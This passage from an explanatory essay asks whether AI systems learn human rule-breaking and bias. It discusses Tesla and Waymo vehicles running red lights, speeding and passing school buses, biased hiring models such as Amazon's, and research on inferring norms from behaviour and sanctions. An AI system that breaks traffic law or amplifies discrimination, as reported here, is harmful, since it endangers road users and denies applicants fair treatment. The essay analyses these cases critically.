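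Those samples show that when the system speeds, it mostly keeps to the descriptive norm. They can't show how often it speeds, because they contain only driving above the detected limit. They also leave out speeding that occurs when the system detects too high a limit and stays within it. For example, a car doing 44 in a 30 zone would not enter the sample if it had registered the limit as 50.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

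NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened investigation PE25012, which covers about 2.9 million Teslas. The agency had counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries in all. Most reports concerned cars that entered an intersection against a red light or moved into a lane of oncoming traffic. Six of the crashes happened after a car entered an intersection on red.

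The AAA Foundation's survey found that ordinary drivers also run lights that have just turned red, but at least some of the Teslas seem to have stopped completely and then set off while the light was still red. Several incidents also happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. A general habit copied from drivers should produce incidents at many intersections, whereas a confusing arrangement of signals could cause repeated errors at one. Human drivers also move into oncoming traffic too rarely for imitation to be an obvious cause. In most of these cases, a misreading or a planning error therefore looks more likely than a learned habit, though the published reports are too brief to confirm it.

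Tesla's internal records might help show whether its driving system learned to run red lights from human drivers. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (December 2025), NHTSA cited 62 complaints and asked for a timeline of every crash, including what the system had perceived, whether that was accurate, and whether it conflicted with map data. If a car registered a red light as green, there is no need to suppose that it learned to run red lights, but a simple misreading is ruled out if it registered red and drove on anyway.

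In its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), NHTSA moved the deadline for most of Tesla's answers from January 19 to February 23. Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, and it expected to prepare detailed answers for only 10 incidents a week.

Reuters still listed the investigation, PE25012, as active in May 2026. (NHTSA says a separate investigation, into how FSD performs in poor visibility, has moved to an engineering analysis.) PE25012 may end without a public answer about causes. FSD leaves the driver responsible for obeying traffic law, so NHTSA is looking particularly at whether drivers had enough warning to step in, and it can decide that without knowing where the behavior came from.

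### Speeding with nobody at the wheel

A driver's choice of speed setting can't explain speeding by Tesla's robotaxis, because they have no driver. Videos from their first days in Austin, in June 2025, appeared to show one car speeding and another in the wrong lane, and NHTSA asked Tesla for information, as Insurance Journal reported in *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025).

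In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, stresses that this is not yet an investigation, and it is separate from PE25012. The file covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and rests on three social media videos and four recorded incidents, with no crashes. NHTSA has until about January 21, 2027 to grant or deny the petition.

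The remaining explanations are Tesla's own settings, a learned habit or a misreading. School zones are easy to misread because the lower limit often applies only at certain hours or while lights are flashing. A car can read the number correctly and still fail to detect that the limit is in force. People also speed past schools, so the car may have learned the habit from them. Seven pieces of evidence are too few to tell these explanations apart.

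### Waymo's assertive cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a reputation for timid cars, but in late 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that they had begun to drive much more aggressively. A Waymo product director told the paper that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", which it needed to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic. Much assertive driving is legal, such as taking a gap that a timid car would leave. But in September 2025 police in San Bruno, south of the city, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn and could not ticket a driver because the car had none.

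Waymo says it chose to make its cars more assertive. The cars may still have learned this from people, since a company can make its cars more assertive by training them on more assertive drivers. Waymo's public statements do not explain the U-turn, which could equally be an unrelated mistake.

Waymo's cars have also driven past stopped school buses with their stop arms out, in Atlanta and Austin. The company updated the software of its whole fleet in late 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA is now checking whether the update worked, because most of the incidents happened after it. Waymo tried to stop this behavior, so a deliberate setting is the least likely cause. The software may be failing to recognize the bus, or it may be recognizing the bus and responding wrongly, and only the second failure could be a habit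 learned from drivers.

### When a benchmark excuses the violation

Researchers could measure imitation more directly than any of these reports do. They would count how often people break a rule in a driving dataset, train a planner (the part of a system that chooses the car's path) on that dataset, and count how often the planner breaks the same rule in the same scenes.

NAVSIM v2, a 2025 benchmark for planners, uses a scoring rule that would hide the result. It penalizes a planner for violations such as ignoring a traffic light or driving on the wrong side, but waives the penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the recorded scene. The waiver is meant for cases such as a driver having to cross the center line to get around a parked truck, where a planner should not lose points for doing the same.

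But the waiver applies regardless of the driver's reason. Suppose drivers run a red light out of impatience in 3 of 100 scenes. A planner that runs the light in exactly those three scenes gets the same traffic-light score as one that stops in all 100.

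## What happens when the behavior to be copied is biased?

A driver doing 33 in a 25 mph zone can compare her speedometer with the sign, but a recruiter who rejects an applicant from one ethnic group and hires a similar one from another has no such check, and may sincerely believe that the second applicant was better. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers applications that were identical apart from the name. Names like Lakisha and Jamal drew significantly fewer callbacks than names like Emily and Greg.

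Biased decisions probably draw fewer sanctions than bad driving, because a rejected applicant sees only her own result and can't tell how the employer treated others. Automated screening hides even more from applicants. They might never know an employer had used it, which would make it very hard to sue, according to critics cited in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018).

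The people a bias harms may also be missing from the data. A dashcam films the pedestrians that a speeding car passes, but an employer has performance reviews only for the people it hired, and no record of those who didn't apply because they expected to be rejected.

### A hiring example

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to a company. Their résumés are equally good, and the two groups would do the work equally well on average. The company's recruiters hire 600 people from A and 300 from B. In group A, 900 applicants went to Northern College and 100 to Southern College, which is just as good. In group B, 100 went to Northern and 900 to Southern.

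The company then trains a model to predict from a résumé whether its recruiters would hire the person, and leaves out the group label. The recruiters hired 570 of the 1,000 Northern graduates (540 from A and 30 from B) but only 330 of the 1,000 Southern graduates (60 from A and 270 from B). The model therefore scores Northern graduates at 57% and Southern graduates at 33%. The average score is 54.6% in group A and 35.4% in group B. Leaving out the label reduces the gap from 30 points to about 19, or 64% of its original size.

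The share of the gap that survives depends on how well the résumé reveals the group. A Northern graduate has a 90% chance of belonging to group A, and a Southern graduate has a 10% chance. This chance averages 82% among members of A and 18% among members of B, a difference of 64 points, so 64% of the gap survives. A second, independent clue of the same strength, such as a sports club, would raise that share to 78%, and a third would raise it to 90%.

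The gap grows again when the company uses the scores to hire. If it fills 900 jobs from the top of the ranking, breaking ties at random, every job goes to a Northern graduate.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired by the recruiters | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| Model's average score | 54.6% | 35.4% | 19.2 |
| Hired from the top of the model's ranking | 81% | 9% | 72 |

The same thing happened at the red light, where an agent that maximized an inferred reward turned a 60% habit into a fixed one.

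Only some of the recruiters may be responsible for the gap. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, note that human hiring discrimination is concentrated among a minority of employers. If half of the recruiters in the example had hired 60% of both groups, and the other half had hired 60% of A and nobody from B, the totals would be the same. A model trained on all the recruiters' decisions would then bring the bias to offices that had treated both groups equally.

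### Amazon and the trouble with old cases

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a program that a British medical school built in the 1980s to sort applicants, using admission files from earlier years as training data. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the people who made the earlier selections had done so.

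Amazon's hiring tool is the better-known case. A team in Edinburgh began work in 2014 and built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models gave applicants one to five stars and learned from résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realized that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. According to Dastin's sources, the tool penalized résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges. It also favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

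Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but it could not be sure the models wouldn't rely on others. It had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

No published figures confirm the common view that the model copied biased recruiters. Isley and colleagues point out that a model can penalize the word "women's" even if the past decisions were fair. If something relevant to the job is missing from its data and is more common among men, the model will use signs of gender as a substitute. Dastin's sources also said the tool recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, so bias was not its only defect.

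In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger dataset of 4 million real applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened. About 26% of the applications from Black applicants went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants by US legal standards. For Asian applicants, the figure was about 15%. These figures show a disparity, but again they don't show whether the algorithms learned it from human recruiters.

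### How much of a bias gets through

Isley and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the bias themselves. They took 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as correct. They then raised the men's scores by an average of b points and lowered the women's by the same amount, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5. Models learned to predict the altered scores without a gender field, using text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts.

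To measure the bias, the researchers rewrote each application to look male or female, changing names, pronouns, titles and similar cues, and compared the predictions. The theoretical result, which the measurements matched almost perfectly, was

bias in favor of men = −0.67 + 0.912 × 2b.

The added gap between men and women is 2b, so about 91% of it carried over. The corresponding figure in the hiring example was 64%. At b = 2.5, an application from a man scored about 3.9 points higher than the same application from a woman, and when the researchers admitted the top 20%, almost no women got in. The true quality of the admitted class also fell, because weaker men displaced stronger women.

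The −0.67 is an example of their alternative explanation for Amazon. The model favored women when trained on the original scores, but the bias almost disappeared when they gave it more information about past academic performance.

Removing the cues didn't solve the problem. Given one application from a man and one from a woman, a separate model identified which was which 99.6% of the time, and 81% of the time even after the researchers had neutralized names, pronouns and similar cues. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports a similar problem in lending. In simulated loan applications, language models still charged different interest rates when the only hint of race was indirect, such as the college attended.

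Isley and colleagues got much better results by asking the admissions staff what should count, turning the answers into 396 measures, and having a language model score every application on them. Models trained on these measures showed virtually no bias at any level of b, and they selected the strongest classes. The list of criteria is information about what the staff approve of, and it came from their answers rather than their decisions. But the models still learned how much each criterion matters from the biased scores. If women do more public service, training on those scores could lead the models to undervalue it.

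A model trained on inconsistent decisions can greatly amplify a small bias in them. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked 50 people whether arrays of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers labeled arrays "more sad" 65% of the time. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3-point tilt toward "sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they gave the same tilt to random labels, it classified every array as sad, because the tilt was the only pattern it could learn. Recruiters' choices among equally good applicants may be much like those random labels.

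### When a model does not inherit the bias

The models discussed so far learned to predict what people decided. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that the result can be the opposite when a model instead predicts how the decisions turned out.

In the hiring example, suppose that recruiters learn from interviews how productive each applicant would be, but the company's files don't record the interviews. Productivity is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups. The recruiters hire applicants from group A who are above 40 but only those from group B who are above 70, which gives the same 600 and 300 hires as before. The hires from B therefore average 85, compared with 70 for those from A, so a model trained on the performance of past hires will favor group B. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and it becomes stronger as the recruiters become more biased.

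The table applies the three kinds of training they compare to this example, with the group label included.

| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B | Effect of the recruiters' bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the recruiters hired the person | 60% | 30% | Inherited |
| Performance, counting rejected applicants as zero | 42 | 25.5 | Inherited |
| Performance, among hires only | 70 | 85 | Reversed |

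Bias reversal doesn't make the model accurate. Both groups really average 50, so the model overrates everyone, and group B most of all.

The proof assumes that the company sees performance only for people it hired, that its recruiters knew something that isn't in the files, and that they discriminated by setting a higher bar for one group. Discrimination based on stereotypes might work differently. The proof also assumes that the company measures performance fairly, which is doubtful if the biased recruiters' colleagues write the reviews. If they mark people from group B down by more than 15 points, the model will favor group A again. Leaving out the group label can also reverse the effect if other features reveal the group imperfectly, although it would not in the example with the two colleges.

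Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on records of police stops in New York City from 2008 to 2013. They simulated increasing bias by lowering the threshold for searching Black pedestrians relative to white ones. As the simulated bias increased, a model trained on what the searches found rated fewer Black pedestrians as high-risk, while a model trained to predict the searches themselves rated more of them as high-risk. Because the bias was simulated to fit the theory, the test doesn't establish that police bias takes this form.

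Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors used outcomes in the same way in their study of bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained an algorithm on defendants whom New York City judges had released before trial, to predict which of them would fail to appear in court. In one simulation, following its predictions could cut crime (which here covers missed court dates) by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to about 42% fewer people without increasing crime. The researchers found that such gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

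Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. To address this, the researchers relied partly on cases being assigned more or less at random to judges, some of whom are more lenient than others. They could then compare strict judges with an algorithm that started from a lenient judge's releases and jailed the riskiest of those defendants. Their larger simulation also had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar files. The simulated result counts as an improvement only if missed court dates are what bail decisions should prevent, and judges may care about other things too.

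Predicting outcomes works for bail because courts can observe whether a defendant turns up. No later event shows whether crossing on red was acceptable, so a learner still needs people's judgments to determine that.

### Why approval ratings may not help

People asked to judge each decision may share the bias, or acquire it from the model. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, new participants at first called 49.9% of the arrays of faces "more sad". They then saw the biased network's answer after each of their own. Over 300 arrays, their share of "more sad" answers averaged 56%, and it reached 61% in the last block. People may hold their views about hiring more firmly than these quick judgments about faces.

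Language models offer indirect evidence, since their developers train them further to fit human norms and preferences. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on paired résumés. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favored White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, as human employers tend to, but the direction reversed in later generations. Wang and colleagues found a similar reversal across 29 models. Human employers had given equally qualified Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses, while models with this further training favored them by 9%. The penalty for disabled candidates was 41% among human employers and 6% among these models.

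Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after the further training and found that it made the disability penalty about two and a half times as large. The increase is less serious than it sounds, because the models had hardly responded to anything on the résumé beforehand, and the training increased the weight of qualifications even more. But the penalty remained, possibly because the training data contain less about disability. In the safety data of one model family, examples advocating equality for disabled people were 34% rarer than those advocating gender equality and 40% rarer than those advocating racial equality. Those data consist of example responses, not ratings, but raters could just as easily overlook a bias that people seldom discuss.

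Raters who reject a bias may still approve every instance of it. Suppose people who all call ethnic discrimination completely unacceptable review the company's 2,000 hiring decisions one at a time. Every hire was qualified, and with only 900 jobs available, no single rejection looks wrong. The raters might give every decision +2 on a scale from −4 to +4, and a model that gave more weight to higher-rated decisions would still learn to hire 60% of group A and 30% of group B. A rater can object to speeding after seeing one clip of a car doing 60 past a 25 mph sign, but to object to the hiring bias, raters would have to see the two hiring rates, or two equally good résumés with opposite results.

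## Can a learner tell from behavior alone that a norm is being broken?

An employer can expose a hiring bias by comparing many decisions, but comparing many pedestrians at a red light does not reveal whether those who cross are breaking a rule they believe in. At least three explanations fit the 600 who crossed and the 400 who waited equally well:

- 40% of people hold a strict norm against crossing on red and always obey it, while the other 60% see nothing wrong with crossing and always do it.
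- Everyone endorses the norm but yields to temptation 60% of the time.
- Nobody endorses the norm, and on any given day 40% of people are in no hurry and happy to stand at the curb.

In each case, a pedestrian picked at random crosses with probability 0.6. The data therefore have the same likelihood, 0.6⁶⁰⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰⁰, under all three explanations, and recording another million strangers would not help tell them apart. The difference matters because an agent should wait if everyone endorses the norm, can cross if nobody does, and has to deal with a disagreement if people are split.

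Watching the same people more than once helps a little. The table shows what to expect if 1,000 people each come to the light twice.

| What is true of the pedestrians | Cross twice | Cross once | Never cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% hold a strict norm and obey it | 600 | 0 | 400 |
| Everyone endorses the norm and yields 60% of the time | 360 | 480 | 160 |
| Nobody endorses it, and hurry varies from day to day | 360 | 480 | 160 |
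| Nobody endorses it, and the same 40% are never in a hurry | 600 | 0 | 400 |

If about 480 people cross once and wait once, the learner can rule out a population made up only of people who always wait and people who always cross. But it still can't tell whether anyone endorses a rule against crossing, because both mixed and consistent behavior can arise without a norm. People who cross only when they're in a hurry can look the same as people who believe in waiting but sometimes give in to temptation. Someone who always waits may do so on principle or may just never be in a hurry. Recording how rushed each person was wouldn't settle the question, because being late makes people more likely to cross whether or not they endorse the rule.

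### Any preference fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into actions. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and weakness of will. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy, p(R) = π, which is what she does in each situation. The learner observes π and tries to work out R.

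A learner cannot tell from behavior alone that a norm is being broken. For any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and outputs the observed policy π. R and this planner together fit the behavior perfectly, so behavior cannot rule out any reward function. More data would not help, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows π completely.

A pedestrian who always crosses on red may want to cross and act on that desire, may want to wait but always do the opposite of what she wants, or may want nothing in particular and cross by reflex. An agent that guesses her preferences wrong can do a lot of damage. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function that fits her behavior makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

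When too many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A short program can compute π from any pair that fits, by applying p to R, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. But three absurd pairs come very close to that minimum:

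- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same rewards made negative.

Each pair needs only π and a few extra lines of code. If a learner chose the pair in which people are rewarded for whatever they do, it would conclude that nobody acts against their own wishes, so it could never detect someone breaking a norm they endorse.

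Choosing the simplest account also doesn't separate a sensible account from its opposite. If a planner p with reward R fits the behavior, so does reward −R with a planner that flips the sign of its reward and then does what p would do. The two sign flips cancel out, and the second account needs very little extra code.

The last step of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that any reasonable account of a person is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as irrational, and a person's own view changes over time. If the conjecture is false, the right account could be as simple as the absurd ones, but a learner still couldn't tell which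 one was right.

The inference may still be possible, since people constantly judge what others want and where they fall short, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and suggest building some of these into the learner. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption. It assumes the planner is noisy but unbiased, so a learner using it infers from 600 crossings that people prefer to cross.

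Asking people doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because what they say is also behavior. If a pedestrian says "I shouldn't have done that", it is still mathematically possible that she wants the opposite of what she says. A learner that believes her is assuming that people usually mean what they say, which is far more plausible than assuming that they always do what they want.

### When compliance is costly

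A learner could also plausibly assume that people rarely go to trouble without a reason. If you see a diner carry her tray across a large cafeteria in a country you don't know, you might guess that people there are supposed to return their trays, since few people enjoy the walk. Tan and Ong (2019) turned this reasoning into probability models in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*. Each person in the models has her own desires, but a norm applies to everyone in the setting, so evidence about it accumulates from one person to the next.

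Suppose that 60% of diners return their trays if there is a norm and 10% if there isn't, and that both possibilities start out equally likely. (These numbers are invented.) Each returned tray multiplies the odds in favor of a norm by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each abandoned tray multiplies them by 0.4/0.9 = 0.44. If two diners return their trays and three don't, the odds are

6² × 0.44³ ≈ 3.2 to 1,

so the probability of a norm rises from 50% to 76%, even though most people broke it. This is a clear improvement on the learning methods that simply side with the majority.

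The result depends heavily on how many people would comply without a norm. If 40% of diners would return their trays anyway, the same five observations lower the probability of a norm to 40%. At the red light, if nobody endorses the norm, then 40% of people would have waited anyway. A learner could check this at a similar crossing where the signal is broken and dark. If hardly anyone waits there when the road is empty, the 400 people who waited at the red light must have been responding to it. They may still have done so from habit or fear of a fine, and the comparison doesn't show what the other 600 believed.

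Tan and Ong tested whether people reason this way. They had 200 Americans read two short stories online, one about a diner who leaves a tray on the table and one about a pedestrian who drops some paper. They used some participants' answers to set the probabilities in the models and compared the models' results with other participants' judgments. The model in which norms affect both desires and actions had a correlation with people's judgments of 0.94 for the tray and 0.93 for the litter. A model with desires but no norms did just as well for the tray but worse for the litter, at 0.77.

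In both stories, participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after seeing someone break it, but their confidence rose again if a bystander objected. Many were almost certain of the norm from the start because they already knew about trays and litter. The study shows how people infer norms but does not test whether their inferences are correct.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) chose the norms themselves, so they could check what a learner inferred. Their simulated agents picked apples in orchards that regrew more slowly as a nearby river got dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory, a duty for cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty, and a duty for farmers to pay the cleaners in apples. A newcomer started with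 68 possible norms. For each one, it calculated how the others would probably act if that norm were in force, given what they stood to gain, and then updated the norm's probability based on what they did.

The newcomer learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. By the end, it had accepted 83% of the real norms with at least 95% confidence, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. That means roughly nine of its approximately 13 accepted norms did not exist. After 75 steps, 47% of the norms it had accepted were real, but it had found only a quarter of the real norms.

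Some of the false norms overlapped with real ones, since a rule about a river that is 40% dirty covers many of the same cases as a rule about one that is 30% dirty. Others were about situations that never arose. The newcomer concluded that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55% dirty, but it had never seen anyone do so because the cleaners kept the river from getting that dirty.

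The newcomer also missed a real norm because it was hard to keep, a problem that matters at the red light too. Farmers had to chase after their cleaners to pay them and often failed to, so the newcomer ended up giving the duty to pay an average probability of only 0.4. In another experiment, with several generations of agents, all the duties died out, even though every agent was motivated to follow the norms it believed in. The agents were unsure of the norms and changed which ones they followed every 10 steps, so they may have abandoned many duties halfway, leaving the next generation with less to learn from.

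Neither experiment included agents who knew a norm, endorsed it and broke it on purpose. The method could probably handle some such agents, as the tray example suggests, but only if it allowed for deliberate violations. A learner that assumes people nearly always obey their norms will treat 600 crossings as strong evidence that there is no norm.

### What people avoid

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, infer norms from the options that people pass up. Their program takes a person's actions, works out the goal, and generates other plans that would have reached it. If travelers from Aberdeen to Paris never change planes in London, although many routes go through it, passing through London may be banned. A step that every traveler takes may be an obligation.

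The basic version assumes that nobody breaks a norm, so a single trip through London removes the ban. An extended version divides the number of times people avoid something they could have done by the number of times they do it, and accepts a ban if the ratio exceeds a threshold. At the red light the ratio is 400/600, or 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would recover the ban on crossing, but it would also ban anything that more than a third of people avoid. If 700 out of 1,000 drivers avoid a road because it is full of potholes, the ratio is 2.3, so by this measure the evidence for a ban is stronger for that road than for crossing on red.

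Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost can produce false norms of this kind. The only test they describe uses a simulated road network in which every driver complied with the norms. The program identified those norms, but it also found many false obligations when it had observed only a few trips. Accounting for costs, as Oldenburg and Tan do, should help with the potholes, because a selfish driver would avoid them too.

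### When people are watched

Behavior can also reveal a norm if it changes when others are watching. Suppose 60% of pedestrians cross on red when they are alone, but only 20% do so when a stranger is watching. If they saw nothing wrong with crossing and thought nobody else objected, they would have no reason to change their behavior. The drop therefore suggests that they expect disapproval. In Bicchieri's terms, this is evidence of a normative expectation, but weaker evidence that the pedestrians endorse the rule. Each of them might privately see no harm in crossing and wrongly assume that the stranger does.

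What a learner can infer from how people act when watched depends on who is watching. A police officer can impose a fine, so drivers who brake when they see a patrol car may care only about the formal rule. A stranger waiting at the light also sets an example, which people may simply copy. A better test would compare a stranger looking at the pedestrian with one waiting with his back turned, since both set the same example.

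Attempts to hide something are similarly ambiguous. A man who looks over his shoulder before dropping a wrapper probably expects someone to object, but people also hide birthday presents and cover the keypad when they enter a PIN. Violations that people hide successfully are also missing from the data. If drivers know that a camera is recording them, their log may show fewer violations than they usually commit, making it closer to the injunctive norm but a poor record of the descriptive one.

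### From common to right

People often treat what is common as a guide to what is right. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) found that people strongly associate commonness with approval, infer each from the other, and even mix them up in memory. Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, confirmed in nine experiments that a behavior's commonness affects how moral people think it is. Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017) describes how participants watched a game in which players could keep a sum of money or invest it for the group's benefit. Participants judged investing more moral than keeping the money, but they judged either choice more moral, and less deserving of a penalty, when most players made it.

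Children make a similar inference even about behavior with no moral stakes. Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2016), in *So it is, so it shall be*, told participants about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who did harmless things differently, such as eating different foods. Children aged 4 to 13 tended to disapprove of a Hibble who behaved like a Glerk. The tendency weakened with age, and adults generally did not object. *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* reports the tendency in mainland China as well. Goldring and Heiphetz (2020) found that people's moral judgments depended more on what was common in their own group than in others.

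These results could mean that people change their own moral views or only their beliefs about what others approve of. In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) measured both across six studies with 2,671 participants. Participants read about behaviors such as talking in a library, cheating on a test or stealing a coworker's lunch, and learned that either 20% or 80% of the people in the story were doing it. In five of the studies, they rated each behavior before and after learning this. The table combines the results of those five studies, in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

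| Belief | After learning that 80% do it | After learning that 20% do it |
|---|---|---|
| Most people approve of it | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| Other people think it is moral | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| I think it is moral | +0.007 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| I would do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

Learning that a behavior was common greatly changed what participants thought others approved of, but barely changed their own moral judgments. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Lindström and colleagues, in which moral judgments did shift. The results may differ because participants already had firm views about cheating and stealing, whereas few people have firm views about how much to invest in an unfamiliar game.

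Whether it is a mistake to infer that common behavior is right depends on what "right" means. Andreas Olsson, who led the research with the investment game, told Karolinska Institutet that the idea rests on "flawed logic that confuses facts with moral values". Tworek and Cimpian (2016) attribute the inference partly to a bias in how people explain things. For example, people tend to explain the custom of giving roses on Valentine's Day by the beauty of roses, and overlook explanations unrelated to the flowers' own qualities. Giving roses then seems like a good thing to do, but that conclusion is unsupported if the explanation is wrong.

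When a thousand people cross on red, a learner cannot assume that their choices are a thousand independent opinions that crossing is acceptable. People may cross because they are late or because others are crossing, so the number who cross is not enough to show that it is acceptable.

It is still reasonable to infer that others approve of a common behavior, because descriptive and injunctive norms usually agree. Commonness can even help make a behavior right when a rule exists to coordinate people, as with driving on one side of the road. The results of Deutchman and colleagues fit this fairly well. Participants' own moral judgments were more favorable when a behavior was more common for conventional behaviors and matters of fairness, but not for harmful acts.

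A learner who ignores temptation can still infer too much approval from how common a behavior is. Suppose 80% of the behaviors people approve of are common, and 20% of those they disapprove of. Learning that a behavior is common then multiplies the odds that people approve of it by four. But among tempting behaviors, such as speeding, perhaps 60% of the disapproved ones are common too, and the factor falls to 1.3. Cheating and stealing are tempting, so the participants may have inferred too much approval, though the studies did not measure approval independently to check this.

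Inferring approval from common behavior can mislead a whole community, even when the inference is sensible. Participants who learned that most people did something concluded that others approved of it more, but their own view hardly changed. If everyone in a town reasons this way about speeding, they will all overestimate their neighbors' approval of it, and a learner that draws the same inference from traffic will make the same mistake.

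## What do rebukes, complaints and penalties reveal?

When most drivers on a road speed, speeding looks more acceptable than residents think it is. But people also honk, glare and complain to the council, and a learner can use these reactions as evidence of what people disapprove of. To do this, it has to detect the reaction, identify the act that prompted it, and generalize from that act to a rule.

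The learner can go wrong at each step. Suppose a man crosses on red while looking at his phone, with his dog off the leash, and a woman at the curb shakes her head. The learner may miss the gesture. If it notices, it still has to decide whether she objected to the crossing, the phone or the dog, or shook her head for an unrelated reason. If she objected to the crossing, the rule could forbid crossing on red always or only in front of children.

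### Twelve rebukes in 600 crossings

Suppose bystanders saw all 600 pedestrians who crossed on red, and rebuked 12 of them. Suppose also that rebukes follow 2% of crossings if there is a norm against crossing, and 0.2% if there is none, because a few people scold strangers for reasons of their own. Each rebuke then multiplies the odds in favor of a norm by 0.02/0.002 = 10, and each crossing that passes without comment multiplies them by 0.98/0.998 = 0.982. Together, the 600 crossings multiply the odds by

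10¹² × (0.98/0.998)⁵⁸⁸ ≈ 22 million.

The learner is now almost certain that the norm exists, even though most people broke it. Each of the 588 silences is only weak evidence against the norm, because the learner expected silence nearly every time whether or not the norm existed. One rebuke outweighs about 126 silences. Five rebukes would have been enough to favor the norm, but with four, the total evidence would have leaned slightly against it.

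A learner that expects people to rebuke half of all violations reaches the opposite conclusion from the same data. It expected about 300 rebukes and saw 12, so it concludes that no norm exists, at odds of roughly 10¹⁴⁸ to 1. It is safer to leave the rate open. If the learner treats every enforcement rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely when a norm exists, the odds are about 320,000 to 1 in favor of the norm.

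The rate at which people would rebuke crossings without a norm matters just as much. If it were 1% instead of 0.2%, the 22 million would drop to about 10. A learner could estimate this rate from how often people get rebuked for crossing on green.

### From sanctions to rules

*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2013) simulates a park where littering is forbidden. When an agent sees someone yell at another agent, it searches recent events for sequences that often come before a yell. It uses association rule mining, a technique shops use to find products that customers buy together. If littering comes before most of the yells, a ban on littering becomes a candidate norm, which the agent then checks in a separate step. Like other early programs for learning norms from reactions, this one does not calculate odds.

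Obligations are harder to learn, because the sanction is for something the person did not do. A waiter might scold a diner who ordered, ate, paid and left, even though none of those acts was wrong. The learner has to compare this diner with others who did the same things without being scolded, and notice that they also left a tip.

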